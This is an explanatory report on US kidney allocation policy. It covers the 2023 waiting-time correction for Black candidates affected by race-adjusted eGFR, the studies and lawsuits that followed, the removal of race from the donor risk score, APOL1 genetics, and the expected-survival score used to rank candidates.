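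The OPTN board voted unanimously in December 2022 to correct those dates, and the order took effect on January 5, 2023, according to HRSA's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. Each hospital had to notify its candidates, assess every Black candidate and search for old laboratory results. To restore a candidate's waiting time, the hospital needed a result that gave an eGFR above 20 with the race term but 20 or below without it. It then sent the evidence to the OPTN and told the patient the outcome.

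Hospitals had until January 3, 2024 to review the candidates already on their waiting lists. They must still assess newly registered candidates, according to the OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. This duty should matter less over time, as fewer new candidates will have old race-adjusted results in their records.

The credit can cover years before dialysis, as it did for Dexter Welch, a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In September 2011, a test put his eGFR at 23 with the race term and 19 without it. He started dialysis in April 2018 and joined the list in 2019, with waiting time counted from the start of dialysis. In late 2023, Vanderbilt found the 2011 result, and UNOS added the 2,417 days between that test and his first dialysis, which were worth 6.62 points in the ranking.

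The order gave Welch more waiting time than the ordinary rule would have. Even without a race term, he would have earned time from 2011 only if he had registered then. The order credits patients as if an accurate result would have led to immediate registration. That may be right for some patients and generous to others, but no hospital could reconstruct what each doctor would have done.

For Welch, the credit came too late to help. Vanderbilt had made him inactive in October 2022 because of his poor health.

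Other patients benefited quickly. Jazmin Evans, a doctoral student in Philadelphia, learned of the change in March 2023 after four years on dialysis. Her hospital raised her waiting time to about eight years, and she received a kidney that July. Durham also reports that two Jefferson Health hospitals in Philadelphia adjusted the waiting time of 405 patients, 122 of whom had received transplants sooner as a result. Pooja Singh, who runs the kidney division there, said these patients would eventually have received a kidney, but possibly a year or two later.

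According to the complaint in Welch's case, hospitals nationwide had obtained 14,849 waiting-time modifications by January 15, 2024, when about 27,500 Black candidates were on the list. Many of the other candidates had never lost time or had no record to prove that they had, so the difference between the two figures does not measure how many hospitals disobeyed. By June 2025 the total had passed 21,000 modifications, and the median gain was 1.7 years.

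### What the two evaluations found

Rohan Khazanchi, Martha Pavlakis and colleagues published the larger evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. Pavlakis chaired the OPTN kidney committee when the order took effect. The study covered 181,314 adult transplant candidates between January 2022 and June 2025, including 56,344 Black candidates, according to BlackDoctor's *Correcting Race-Based Kidney Equations Led to More Kidney Transplants for Black Candidates*.

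The researchers used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend in transplant rates before a policy begins and tests whether the rates depart from it afterwards. *National policy to remedy harms of race-based kidney function estimation* (2026), an announcement of the results, reports that the order was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates.

According to HCPLive's *Rewriting Race-Based eGFR Equation Changed Kidney Transplant Access*, deceased-donor transplant rates rose both for Black candidates on dialysis and for those not yet on it. Living-donor transplants did not change significantly in either group. This supports the view that the increase came from the restored waiting time, which does not affect living donation. A general improvement in Black patients' access to care would probably have raised both kinds of transplant.

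The design still has weaknesses. It had only one year of data before the order, and the OPTN banned the race term halfway through that year. Hospitals also restored the time gradually during 2023, so the trend should not break sharply at any single date. Khazanchi and colleagues call for research on longer-term outcomes and on why centers used the modifications unevenly.

Jesse Schold of the University of Colorado and colleagues found that 32% of Black candidates' listings were modified in the policy's first year, and that those candidates later received deceased-donor kidneys at a significantly higher rate (Glasgow, 2026, *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*). The share calculated from Khazanchi's figures is slightly higher, at about 37% of the Black candidates in the study, which is unsurprising because those figures cover an extra year and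 a half.

Candidates with restored time may have differed from other Black candidates in ways that also helped them get a kidney. To qualify, they needed old test results, and people with many old results have usually had regular medical care. Schold made a similar point about the large variation between centers. Some centers may have been better at finding records, while others may have had more patients who qualified.

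Glasgow also reports that most of the patients who gained waiting time were older and female and had a higher body mass index. This probably means these traits were more common among those patients than among other Black candidates. At one center that published its figures, women made up only 43% of the patients who gained time.

### Other groups and the later slowdown

Khazanchi and colleagues found no significant change in deceased-donor transplant rates for candidates of other races, who could have lost transplants because moving Black candidates up a match run moves others down. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, told HCPLive that correcting the injustice had not taken transplants away from others.

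Candidates of other races plainly did not suffer a large loss, but the evidence doesn't quite rule out a small one. The study included more than twice as many of them as Black candidates, so if every extra transplant for a Black candidate had replaced one for a candidate of another race, the other candidates' transplant rate would have fallen by only about 2.4 per 1,000 listings. A drop that small would be hard to detect, particularly as transplant rates were rising slightly overall. Even so, some individual patients must have waited longer than they otherwise would have.

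Garimella said the gain for Black candidates has flattened over the last two years, and HCPLive reports that transplant rates have begun to decline again. He attributed the flattening to the policy being a one-time correction of "a historical debt". This is plausible, because many candidates who gained several years moved quickly to the top of the list, received a kidney and left. Those who joined later had less lost time to recover, so the rate would slow even if hospitals continued to follow the list order perfectly.

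### Those who got nothing back

*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* gives the clearest account of who missed out. It followed 274 Black patients whom one transplant center had identified as eligible for a waiting-time modification.

| Outcome by April 2024 | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received time back | 109 |
| Lacked the required laboratory records | 104 |
| Had already received a transplant | 26 |
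| Had left the list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

The 109 successful patients recovered a total of 298.5 years of waiting time. The median gain was 1.7 years, the same as in the national data, and individual gains ranged from one month to 21 years.

Almost as many patients gained no waiting time because the center could not find the right test result. Patients without a modification were more likely to have only recent blood tests, taken while they were on dialysis (53%, compared with 33% of those who gained time). Tests taken that late cannot show when kidney function first fell to 20. Patients who saw no kidney specialist until their kidneys failed would therefore have struggled to prove they had lost time, even though poor access to care may have harmed them more than the equation did.

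The order also requires a patient to be on the waiting list, so it could not help Black patients who died before registering, those who became too ill for a transplant, or those whose doctors never referred them. According to Durham, no database counts the people who died because of the race term, whether before or after joining the list. The number of modifications therefore reflects only the harm that hospitals could document and still correct, and the full number of people harmed must be larger.

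### The lawsuits

Patients had filed at least ten lawsuits against UNOS by October 2024 (Robinson, 2024, *Patients Sue UNOS, Hospitals Over Race-Based Calculation for Transplant Eligibility*). Many of the suits rely on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans racial discrimination in programs that receive federal financial assistance. Private plaintiffs can win under Title VI only if they prove the discrimination was intentional.

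In April 2023, Anthony Randall sued UNOS and Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles on behalf of himself and other Black patients. According to his complaint, Cedars-Sinai called him in for a kidney in December 2022. He waited 17 hours without food or drink, then learned that he was the backup and the kidney had gone to someone else. He argued that he would have had a transplant by then if his waiting time had been correct.

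In *Randall v. United Network for Organ Sharing* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California let Randall's main civil rights claims proceed. UNOS had argued that its earlier policies allowed the race term without encouraging it, but Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong said this was a factual dispute for later. She also rejected the argument that Randall had sued too late, because he had no reason to suspect the race term until Cedars-Sinai wrote to patients in March 2023. But he could no longer seek an order to change the system because he had received a kidney after suing.

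Judge Frimpong heard arguments in February 2026 on whether the case could proceed as a class action and reserved her decision, according to Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026). Class status would matter a great deal because Randall proposes to represent Black patients nationwide.

The judge in Welch's case examined the evidence in more detail. On February 19, 2025, Judge Waverly Crenshaw of the federal court in Nashville threw out the Title VI claim against UNOS because UNOS does not receive federal financial assistance. The government pays UNOS under a contract to run the transplant network, and Crenshaw concluded that Congress meant this money as payment for a service.

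Welch's Title VI claim against Vanderbilt survived, as did his claims against both defendants under the Tennessee Human Rights Act. Vanderbilt argued that it had followed the national standard of care and put all patients through the same process, but Crenshaw found enough evidence of intent for a jury to consider. In July 2020, a Vanderbilt executive had announced the end of the race term in a message about removing "sources of racism." Staff then drafted a notice telling patients about a new formula and deliberately did not mention race. Welch did not learn about the race term until more than three years later.

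Welch also had to show that the race term had kept him from getting a transplant. His expert, David Cutler, examined 307 match runs and concluded that Welch would probably have received at least one offer by July 2019 if UNOS had counted his time correctly. Vanderbilt objected that Cutler could show only that Welch would have received more offers. This is a gap in the evidence because centers often decline kidneys, but Crenshaw left it for the jury to weigh.

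Two later rulings went against UNOS. In September 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss Deon Santos and Mark Thompson's claims. Word In Black's *Ending Race-Based Test Helps Black Kidney Patients* (2026) reports that the judge considered their allegations to amount to racial discrimination. Judges assume at this stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that they are. *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Georgia let a Black veteran's Title VI claim against UNOS proceed in February 2026.

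The apparent inconsistency between the Georgia and Tennessee rulings may come from timing. Welch's Title VI claim also survived UNOS's motion to dismiss, because UNOS had not given the court its federal contract. The claim failed only after Crenshaw read the contract. State-law claims may hold up better against UNOS than Title VI claims. Hospitals have less room to dispute that Title VI applies to them, and Vanderbilt did not dispute it.

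UNOS still denies responsibility for how hospitals estimated kidney function. In a filing reported in September 2026, it said its policy was "silent" on how they calculated the scores (Law360, *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*). That reasonably describes the written rule, which required a number of 20 or less and did not prescribe an equation. But UNOS's software used those numbers to rank patients, and Crenshaw found evidence that UNOS knew some of them had been calculated with the race term.

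### The objection to a remedy for one race

Only Black candidates can have waiting time restored under the 2023 order. One objection is that this is itself unequal treatment, because it uses race to decide who moves up the list.

Federal officials have come closest to making this objection in a rule on a different program, a Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) payment scheme that rewards or penalizes hospitals for their kidney transplant performance. When CMS revised the scheme in June 2026, it wrote that allocation and transplant decisions "should not be made on the basis of race," as quoted in The Federalist's *Trump Admin Ends Biden's Organ Transplant by Race Policy* (2026). CMS did not mention the restored waiting time. It also said that decisions should follow medical criteria within the OPTN's framework, which includes the 2023 order.

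Supporters of the order can reply that only Black patients had their results multiplied, so only they could have lost time in this way. Black candidates get the credit only if the hospital finds a test result that the race term pushed above 20, and most have received none. On this view, the order corrects errors in individual records, as a hospital would correct a wrong date.

This reply is strongest for candidates who had already registered when the race term kept them from accruing waiting time, and weaker for someone like Welch, whose credit covers years before he registered. A White patient with a result of 19 in 2011 who also joined the list in 2019 would have received no credit for the time before dialysis, even if the delay was someone else's fault. The OPTN can defend the difference by arguing that the race term may have delayed Black patients' registration, but that effect is harder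 to prove in an individual case than a wrong calculation.

The OPTN could have avoided the distinction by crediting every candidate from their first recorded result of 20 or below. That would have treated Welch and the White patient alike, but it would also have given extra time to anyone with early blood tests, including many patients whom the race term had never affected. The correction would then have helped the patients the term had affected less. Patients who reached a specialist late would still have had no early result to submit.

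## Scoring the donor kidney and removing race from the score

Until October 31, 2024, the national system also used the donor's race to grade kidneys. If the donor was Black, the formula behind the KDPI raised the kidney's expected risk of failure by about 20%. This worsened the kidney's score and could change which candidates were first in line for it. Kidneys from Black donors do fail sooner on average, so the dispute was over whether it was fair to grade an individual kidney by that average.

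### How past transplants produce a score

The score comes from a survival regression that Rao and colleagues published in 2009. They studied nearly 70,000 adults who received a first kidney transplant from a deceased donor between 1995 and 2005, and estimated how much each of the donor's characteristics multiplied the risk of failure. Adding up the terms that apply to a donor and taking the exponential gives the kidney donor risk index (KDRI):

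KDRI = e^(sum of the terms)

The original terms below come from OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI)* (2021), and the current terms come from its 2024 edition.

| Donor characteristic | Original | Since October 31, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.0128 × (age − 40) | 0.0092 × (age − 40) |
| Extra term if under 18 | −0.0194 × (age − 18) | 0.0113 × (age − 18) |
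| Extra term if over 50 | 0.0107 × (age − 50) | 0.0067 × (age − 50) |
| Each 10 cm of height above 170 cm | −0.0464 | −0.0557 |
| Each 5 kg of weight below 80 kg | 0.0199 | 0.0333 |
| Black | 0.1790 | None |
| High blood pressure | 0.1260 | 0.1106 |
| Diabetes | 0.1300 | 0.2577 |
| Death from a stroke | 0.0881 | 0.0743 |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 0.2200 × (creatinine − 1) | 0.2128 × (creatinine − 1) |
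| Extra term if creatinine is over 1.5 | −0.2090 × (creatinine − 1.5) | −0.2199 × (creatinine − 1.5) |
| Hepatitis C | 0.2400 | None |
| Donation after the heart stopped | 0.1330 | 0.1966 |

A KDRI of 1 describes a reference donor who was 40 years old and 170 cm tall, weighed at least 80 kg, had a creatinine level of 1 and had none of the listed conditions. The term for Black donors multiplied the risk by e^0.179, or 1.20.

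The matching software then converts the KDRI to a percentile, the KDPI, by comparing the donor with all donors whose kidneys OPOs recovered in the previous calendar year. A KDPI of 90 means the expected risk for the donor's kidneys is higher than for those of about 90% of that group.

The score separates good kidneys from bad ones only roughly. Its c-statistic is about 0.60, which means that when two recipients' kidneys have different scores, the one with the worse score fails first about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among kidneys transplanted from 2009 to 2019, about 80% of those with a KDPI of 20 were still working after five years, compared with 69% at a KDPI of 80 and 65% at 90, counting a patient's death as a failure.

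### One donor, with and without the race term

The 2021 guide calculates the score for a 52-year-old Hispanic donor who was 183 cm tall and weighed 81 kg. The donor had high blood pressure and a creatinine level of 1.7, died of a stroke, and donated after the heart stopped. Only the donor's race is different in the second column.

| | Hispanic donor | Black donor |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.1750 | 0.1750 |
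| Height | −0.0603 | −0.0603 |
| High blood pressure | 0.1260 | 0.1260 |
| Stroke | 0.0881 | 0.0881 |
| Creatinine | 0.1122 | 0.1122 |
| Donation after the heart stopped | 0.1330 | 0.1330 |
| Race | 0 | 0.1790 |
| **Total** | **0.5740** | **0.7530** |
| KDRI | 1.78 | 2.12 |
| KDPI | About 81 | About 92 |

The race term moves this kidney 11 points and takes it across the 85 line. (The guide prints a KDPI of 57 for the Hispanic donor, but that contradicts its own percentile table for 2019 donors, which gives about 81.)

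The jump was larger in the middle of the scale, where donors' risks are closer together. In the same table, a kidney that would have scored 20 without the race term scored about 39 with it, and one that would have scored 50 scored about 68. Kidneys from Black donors that would otherwise have scored between roughly 70 and 85 scored above 85.

### What a worse score does to a kidney

A worse score can move a kidney into a different KDPI band and change who is offered it first. For example, a kidney that moved from 20 to 39 was no longer offered early to children or to the adults with the longest expected survival. OPTN policy also requires candidates to consent in writing before they can receive a kidney that scores above 85, so fewer people are eligible for it.

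A worse score may also make centers more likely to refuse the kidney. In the six months before the formula changed, 3.5% of kidneys with a KDPI of 0–20 went unused, compared with 25.9% of those at 35–85 and 69.9% of those above 85 (Booker, 2025, *Refit Kidney Donor Profile Index without Race and Hepatitis C Virus*). Much of this difference must come from the condition of the kidneys, so these figures don't show how much the score itself affects refusals.

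The yearly update of the percentile scale allows a better test of whether the above-85 label itself affects use. Kidneys with a KDRI between 1.785 and 1.849 scored above 85 from 2015 to 2017 but not from 2018 to 2020. Their non-use rate was 44.9% in the first period and 39.1% in the second. Other changes in practice could explain part of the fall, but the estimated risk was the same, so the label probably had some effect.

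The race term has a small estimated effect on non-use. Miller, Poff and colleagues (2025), in *Updating the kidney donor risk index*, found that hospitals left 24.5% of Black donors' kidneys unused between 2018 and 2021, compared with 20.7% of other donors' kidneys. Their models predicted that removing race and hepatitis C from the formula would have reduced the number of unused kidneys from Black donors by 39 over those four years, about 1% of the 3,238 that went unused, and increased the number from other donors by 46. KDPI is a percentile, so some kidneys can score better only if others score worse.

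### APOL1 and the average risk

Much of the difference between Black and other donors' kidneys appears to come from the APOL1 gene. Two variants, G1 and G2, arose in sub-Saharan Africa and protected people against sleeping sickness. A person with two copies in any combination (G1/G1, G1/G2 or G2/G2) has the high-risk genotype (Ojo, 2025, *APOL1 kidney disease*). About 13% of Black Americans have it, according to *Contextual factors of implementing APOL1 genetic testing into living kidney donor clinical*.

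In 2011, Reeves-Daniel and colleagues tested deceased donors of African ancestry for APOL1 risk variants and found that kidneys with two variants did worse than kidneys with one or none. *The APOL1 gene and kidney transplantation*, a review, cites several studies in which Black donors' kidneys without risk variants lasted about as long as other donors' kidneys. Kidneys with two variants may already have some damage when transplanted. In biopsies before transplant, they had a 15% lower density of podocytes, cells that form part of the kidney's filter.

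The high-risk APOL1 genotype nearly doubles the risk of late failure, according to *The application of genetic testing technology in kidney transplantation*. As a rough estimate, if 13% of Black donors have kidneys with twice the usual risk and the rest have the usual risk, the average risk for Black donors is 13% higher than for everyone else. The race term was 20% in the original regression and about 16% when Miller and colleagues recalculated it on newer transplants. APOL1 could therefore account for most of the association, but perhaps not all of it.

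Under the same assumptions, the old formula overstated the risk for 87 out of 100 Black donors and greatly understated it for the other 13.

Even the high-risk genotype is a poor predictor of whether a given person will develop kidney disease. It carries a lifetime risk of about 15% to 20%, according to HCPLive (2026). *Kidney transplantation between identical twins with APOL1 homozygote risk alleles* describes an earlier pair of twins who both had the genotype. Eighteen years after the transplant, the recipient's kidney was scarred and leaking protein but still working, and the donor had no sign of kidney disease.

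A larger study of living donors also shows higher risk but mostly good outcomes. Researchers followed 445 Black donors for an average of 18.5 years, and 15% had the high-risk genotype. UCSF (2026) reports that 14.7% of donors with that genotype had mild to moderate loss of kidney function, compared with 6.4% of the others. Only one of the three donors who developed kidney failure had the high-risk genotype.

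The federally funded APOLLO study should give better estimates of how genotype affects transplanted kidneys. It enrolled Black deceased and living donors and the recipients of their kidneys at 13 sites between April 2019 and May 2026. Its main measure is how long the kidneys last, and it does not count a recipient's death as a kidney failure. In August 2026, the federal repository that holds the study's samples listed no publications from it and described the effect of genotype as under study.

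### The refitted formula

The OPTN's Minority Affairs Committee asked SRTR in August 2023 to recalculate the index without donor race or hepatitis C. Miller and colleagues re-estimated the remaining terms using data from 50,769 transplants from 2018 to 2021. The OPTN board approved the new formula in June 2024, and it took effect on October 31, according to HRSA.

The evidence for removing hepatitis C was much stronger than the evidence for removing race. Drugs can now cure hepatitis C after a transplant, and in the newer data the infection no longer predicted graft failure. Its coefficient fell from 0.24 to −0.04, while the coefficient for Black donors fell only from 0.18 to 0.15.

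American Kidney Fund's *Finalized change to OPTN calculation for deceased donor kidneys is a win* argues that the new formula better reflects the likelihood of failure for kidneys from Black donors and donors with hepatitis C. That is right for hepatitis C. For Black donors as a group, the formula probably understates the average risk, because the other donor terms changed by less than 10% when race was removed, which did little to offset the removal. But the new score is probably more accurate for most Black donors, because they don't have the high-risk genotype.

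The refit left predictive accuracy about the same, with a c-statistic still near 0.6. Miller and colleagues note that earlier studies, including *Clinical Utility in Adopting Race-free Kidney Donor Risk Index* (Doshi, Schaubel and colleagues, 2022), also found little loss from removing race. This is compatible with a real average difference in risk between Black donors' kidneys and others, because only 13% of the donors in the refit were Black and a 16% difference in risk changes few of the comparisons that the c-statistic counts. With or without the race term, the model ranked Black donors' kidneys less accurately than other donors' kidneys. It also overestimated the risk for the kidneys with the worst scores, which centers refuse most often.

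Using data from newer transplants also changed the other terms. Donor diabetes now raises the expected risk by 29%, up from 14%, and donation after the heart stopped raises it by 22%, up from 14%. Age counts for less, with a 60-year-old donor's risk now 29% above that of an otherwise identical 40-year-old, down from 44%.

Neither formula includes the donor's sex, because sex was not significant once the regression included the other factors. However, both formulas give worse scores to smaller donors, whose kidneys are generally smaller, and the refit increased this effect. For example, a woman who is 162 cm tall and weighs 65 kg has a higher KDRI than a man of the same age and health who is 175 cm tall and weighs 80 kg. The difference was 13% under the original formula and is now 19%, which is nearly as large as the effect of the old race term.

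### Scores and use since the change

The donor in the worked example now has a KDRI of about 1.71, regardless of race. Judging by the pairs of KDRI and KDPI values in Booker's report, the KDPI is about 79. Under the old formula in 2024, the same kidney would have had a KDPI of about 89 if the donor was Black and about 76 if not.

Booker compared the six months before the change with the six months after.

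| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median KDPI, Black donors | 69 | 58 |
| Median KDPI, White donors | 57 | 64 |
| Median KDPI, Hispanic donors | 46 | 54 |
| Median KDPI, donors with hepatitis C | 68 | 57 |
| Black donors with a KDPI of 0–20 | 7% | 18% |
| Black donors with a KDPI above 85 | 36% | 22% |
| Non-use, Black donors | 31.5% | 29.0% |
| Non-use, White donors | 29.7% | 30.3% |
| Non-use, donors with hepatitis C | 28.5% | 31.0% |
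| Non-use, all donors | 28.9% | 28.7% |

Removing the race term only partly explains the worse scores for White and Hispanic donors. The donors scored after the change were also riskier than the 2023 reference donors the software compared them with. Of all donors after the change, 23% scored above 85, compared with 15% of the reference donors by definition.

Booker also scored the same donors with both formulas, which removes this problem. The new formula placed 34.4% of Black donors in a better KDPI band than the old one did. That is about 360 donors, or roughly 700 kidneys, in half a year. Across all donors, 11.1% moved to a better band and 11.7% to a worse one.

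The fall in non-use of Black donors' kidneys amounts to about 50 kidneys, a change small enough that it could be due to chance. Scores improved by the same amount for kidneys from donors with hepatitis C, yet non-use of those kidneys rose. If a better score were enough to lead centers to accept a kidney, non-use should have fallen in both groups.

The policy looks better in a full year of data. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) reports that the share of Black donors' kidneys that centers used rose from 66.9% to 71.5%, while the share for other donors rose from 70.1% to 72.1%. The increase was 2.6 percentage points larger for Black donors' kidneys. The use of kidneys with hepatitis C again rose no more than the use of those without it. He, Thomas and Reed warn that other regulatory changes in the same year may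 have affected the results.

They found that use of Black donors' kidneys fell within most KDPI bands even as it rose overall. Moving kidneys between bands can produce this pattern even if no center becomes more reluctant to use them. A kidney that moves from a KDPI above 85 to just below it was probably one of the best in its old band and is one of the worst in its new one, so its move lowers the average quality in both.

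The American Kidney Fund hoped the change would shorten Black patients' waits, since they are more likely than others to receive kidneys from Black donors. Black recipients received about half of the transplanted kidneys from Black donors both before and after the change. In Booker's data, however, transplant rates did not change significantly for candidates of any race, and the total number of transplants was almost the same (10,665 before and 10,663 after).

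Recipients did become older. People aged 65 or older received 29.8% of transplants, up from 27.3%, while the shares for children and adults under 50 fell. Transplants of kidneys with a KDPI of 34 or below, the range in which children have general priority, fell from 4,049 to 3,365. The yearly drift in scores probably contributed to the age shift, because it left fewer kidneys in the bands that favor children and younger adults.

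### Replacing race with genotype

A genetic test could identify the minority of Black donors whose kidneys carry the extra risk. Chi-yuan Hsu, who co-wrote the living-donor study, told UCSF that it is "hard to defend not performing genotyping for all Black donor candidates." Most candidates would learn they do not have the high-risk genotype, and centers might then accept more of them. But fewer than half of major transplant centers offered the test to Black living donors in 2019.

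Testing deceased donors is harder because there is little time. The software cannot run a kidney match until it has all eight KDPI inputs, so a genotype would have to be ready as soon as those inputs are, wherever the donor died. The OPTN would also have to decide whom to test. If OPOs tested only donors they recorded as Black, race would still determine who could receive the worse score, and the OPOs would miss high-risk donors recorded as Hispanic or White. Testing everyone would avoid this but would cost more and find very few high-risk donors outside the Black population. A result could also reveal a risk to the donor's relatives, who may not want to know.

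A more accurate score could also lead centers to waste kidneys that would have helped someone, because the genotype's effect is so large. A term that doubled the expected risk would move a kidney from a KDPI of 50 to about 97, whereas the old race term moved it only to about 68. Hospitals still leave two-thirds of kidneys with a KDPI above 85 unused. Yet a conference abstract by Hsu's group suggests that patients who receive high-risk kidneys may live longer than those who stay on dialysis, even though these kidneys fail more often.

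The donor's APOL1 genotype may not be enough to predict whether a transplant will fail. Early evidence links risk variants in the recipient to rejection and loss of the kidney, possibly because APOL1 also acts in immune cells. KDPI gives a kidney the same score for every candidate, so it could not account for the recipient's genes.

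## Scoring expected survival and the place of older patients

The KDPI estimates how long a kidney will last, and the EPTS estimates how long a patient will live after receiving one. Since December 2014 the national system has used both to direct the kidneys expected to last longest to the candidates expected to live longest. Age counts heavily in the EPTS, so hardly anyone over 55 gets this priority. The OPTN worked on the problem for nine years before proposing the present rule, and dropped one plan because it might have broken the law on age discrimination.

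### The formula and three candidates

The score has four inputs: age, diabetes, any previous organ transplant, and years on dialysis. SRTR derived the weights from a survival regression on recipients of deceased-donor kidneys, according to OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) Score* (2025). Diabetes changes the weights of the other three inputs, so the formula is easiest to read in two columns, one for patients with diabetes and one for those without.

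| Item | Without diabetes | With diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Each year of age above 25 | 0.047 | 0.032 |
| Any previous organ transplant | 0.398 | 0.161 |
| Time on dialysis | 0.315 × ln(years + 1) | 0.216 × ln(years + 1) |
| Not on dialysis | 0.130 | −0.218 |
| Diabetes itself | 0 | 1.262 |

The terms add up to a raw score, and a higher score means a greater risk of death after transplant. Because dialysis time enters the formula as a logarithm (ln), the first years on dialysis add more to the score than later ones. The formula does not include race or sex, and it does not distinguish between types of diabetes or count the number of earlier transplants.

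The software turns the raw score into a percentile by comparing the candidate with all adults on a recent waiting list. The examples below use OPTN's *EPTS Mapping Table* (2025), which is based on the list of December 31, 2024. None of the three candidates has had a transplant before, and the first and third are not yet on dialysis.

| | Aged 30, healthy | Aged 45, diabetes, five years of dialysis | Aged 65, healthy |
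|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.235 | 0.640 | 1.880 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 1.262 | 0 |
| Time on dialysis | 0 | 0.387 | 0 |
| Not on dialysis | 0.130 | 0 | 0.130 |
| **Raw score** | **0.365** | **2.289** | **2.010** |
| EPTS | 2% | 55% | 39% |
| Priority for the best kidneys | Yes | No | No |

According to the regression, the 45-year-old's risk of death at any given time after a transplant is about seven times the 30-year-old's. The 65-year-old scores better than the 45-year-old but gains no priority, because the ranking ignores differences between scores above 20%. Without diabetes, the 45-year-old would score exactly 20% and qualify, but about two more months of age and dialysis would push the score above 20%.

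### Who falls in the best 20%

In the 2025 table, the cutoff is a raw score of 1.520. For people waiting for a first transplant, this cutoff sets the following age limits.

| Time on dialysis | Oldest qualifying age without diabetes | Oldest qualifying age with diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 39 |
| 1 year | 52 | 28 |
| 5 years | 45 | None |
| 10 years | 41 | None |

An adult with diabetes who has been on dialysis for more than about 2.3 years cannot qualify for the top 20% at any age. But candidates who joined the list as children keep their pediatric priority whatever their EPTS. The software also places a candidate outside the top 20% if the center has not verified all four inputs.

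The formula also temporarily improves the score of candidates without diabetes when they start dialysis, although starting dialysis is not thought to lengthen life. They lose the 0.130 penalty at once, and the dialysis term takes about six months to replace it. A healthy 55-year-old would therefore enter the top 20% on the first day of dialysis and leave it about four months later.

The c-statistic for EPTS is 0.69, better than the donor index's 0.60, and a model with every available factor reaches only about 0.72. The score distinguishes well between very different patients but poorly between similar ones, so its errors concentrate around the 20% cutoff, the only place where it affects a candidate's rank. These errors may be unfair to a particular 55-year-old, but they waste few years of life overall because candidates just above and below the cutoff have nearly the same expected survival.

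At the extremes the differences are large. A table in Giorgakis, Kapoor and colleagues' *Fixing a Mismatch* (2025) puts ten-year survival at about 75% for the best fifth of scores and 45% for the worst. (Their text gives 85% and 35%, so the figures are only approximate.)

The priority applies almost entirely to kidneys with a KDPI of 20 or less. According to *Impact of Cold Ischemia Time on Allograft Survival and Policy*, kidneys scoring 0 to 19 made up 28% of transplanted kidneys before the 2014 system and 23% after the 250-mile circle took effect.

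### Racial differences without a race term

The formula omits race, but scores still differ by race because Black and Hispanic candidates are more likely than White candidates to have diabetes and, as McKinney and colleagues found, to have spent years on dialysis before joining the list. Four years of dialysis lowers the oldest qualifying age from 54 to 46 for someone without diabetes. Those four years also earn four points in the ranking, so a late referral adds to a candidate's points but also worsens their survival score.

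*Association of Race and Ethnicity With High Longevity Deceased Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2024) measured the effect in 199,444 adults on the list between 2015 and 2020. The first two rows below compare each group with White candidates after adjusting for age. The last row compares deaths among recipients who were in the top 20% and received one of the best kidneys.

| Compared with White patients | Asian | Black | Hispanic |
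|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of an EPTS of 20% or less | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Rate of receiving a kidney with a KDPI of 20 or less | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Death rate after such a transplant | 0.45 | 1.22 | 0.63 |

A Black or Hispanic candidate thus had about half the odds of qualifying that a White candidate of the same age had. The raw gap must be smaller, because minority candidates were younger on average and youth improves the score. Which figure matters more depends on whether age is a fair basis for priority. Someone who accepts age as a criterion can still object that two 45-year-olds get different priority because one saw a kidney specialist years later.

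EPTS cannot fully explain the gap in who receives the best kidneys, because the first two rows show different patterns. Black candidates had much lower odds of qualifying than White candidates but received the best kidneys at a rate only 11% lower, while Asian candidates nearly matched White candidates on the score but received the best kidneys at a rate 30% lower. Location, blood type and tissue matching probably explain some of this difference.

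In the last row, Asian and Hispanic recipients in the top group died at much lower rates than White recipients in the same group, which suggests that EPTS underestimates how long they live. The estimate for Black recipients shows higher mortality than for White recipients, though its margin of error just includes no difference. Adding race to the formula might therefore make the score more accurate, while raising the priority of some minority candidates and lowering that of others. The OPTN has since removed this kind of adjustment from eGFR and the KDPI. Dropping dialysis time would be more defensible, though it would make the score somewhat less accurate because long dialysis is associated with shorter survival.

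Many patients who would qualify for priority don't join the waiting list in time. Jesse Schold and colleagues identified 42,445 patients with kidney failure and a top-20% expected-survival score, according to HealthDay News (2021). Of these, 7,922 joined the list before dialysis. Among the 34,523 who started dialysis first, only 37% joined within three years, and African American patients joined at a lower rate than White patients. Overall, roughly half of the patients entitled to priority for the best kidneys had joined by then. Medicom's *High-priority patients often don't make it to the kidney transplant wait list* points out that patients also lose this priority through delay, since everyone's score worsens with time.

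### How the OPTN arrived at the 20% rule

Before 2014 the ranking depended mostly on waiting time. In 2003 the OPTN board ordered a full review, and a year later it asked for a study of ranking by net lifetime benefit. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) describes more than 50 simulations and three main ideas that the kidney committee rejected.

The first was life years from transplant, or LYFT. For each kidney, the software would have estimated how long every candidate would live with and without it, and favored those with the most to gain. People at two public forums objected that LYFT had too many variables. A candidate's rank could also change greatly from one donor to the next, so centers would not have known whose medical tests to keep up to date.

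The committee also tried sorting candidates and kidneys into five bands each and matching each band of candidates to the corresponding band of kidneys. In simulations, waiting times differed greatly between the candidate bands.

The third idea, published in February 2011, was to match by age. Most kidneys would have gone first to candidates within 15 years of the donor's age. The plan was deliberately simple, but the committee dropped it after hearing that August that it might violate the federal Age Discrimination Act.

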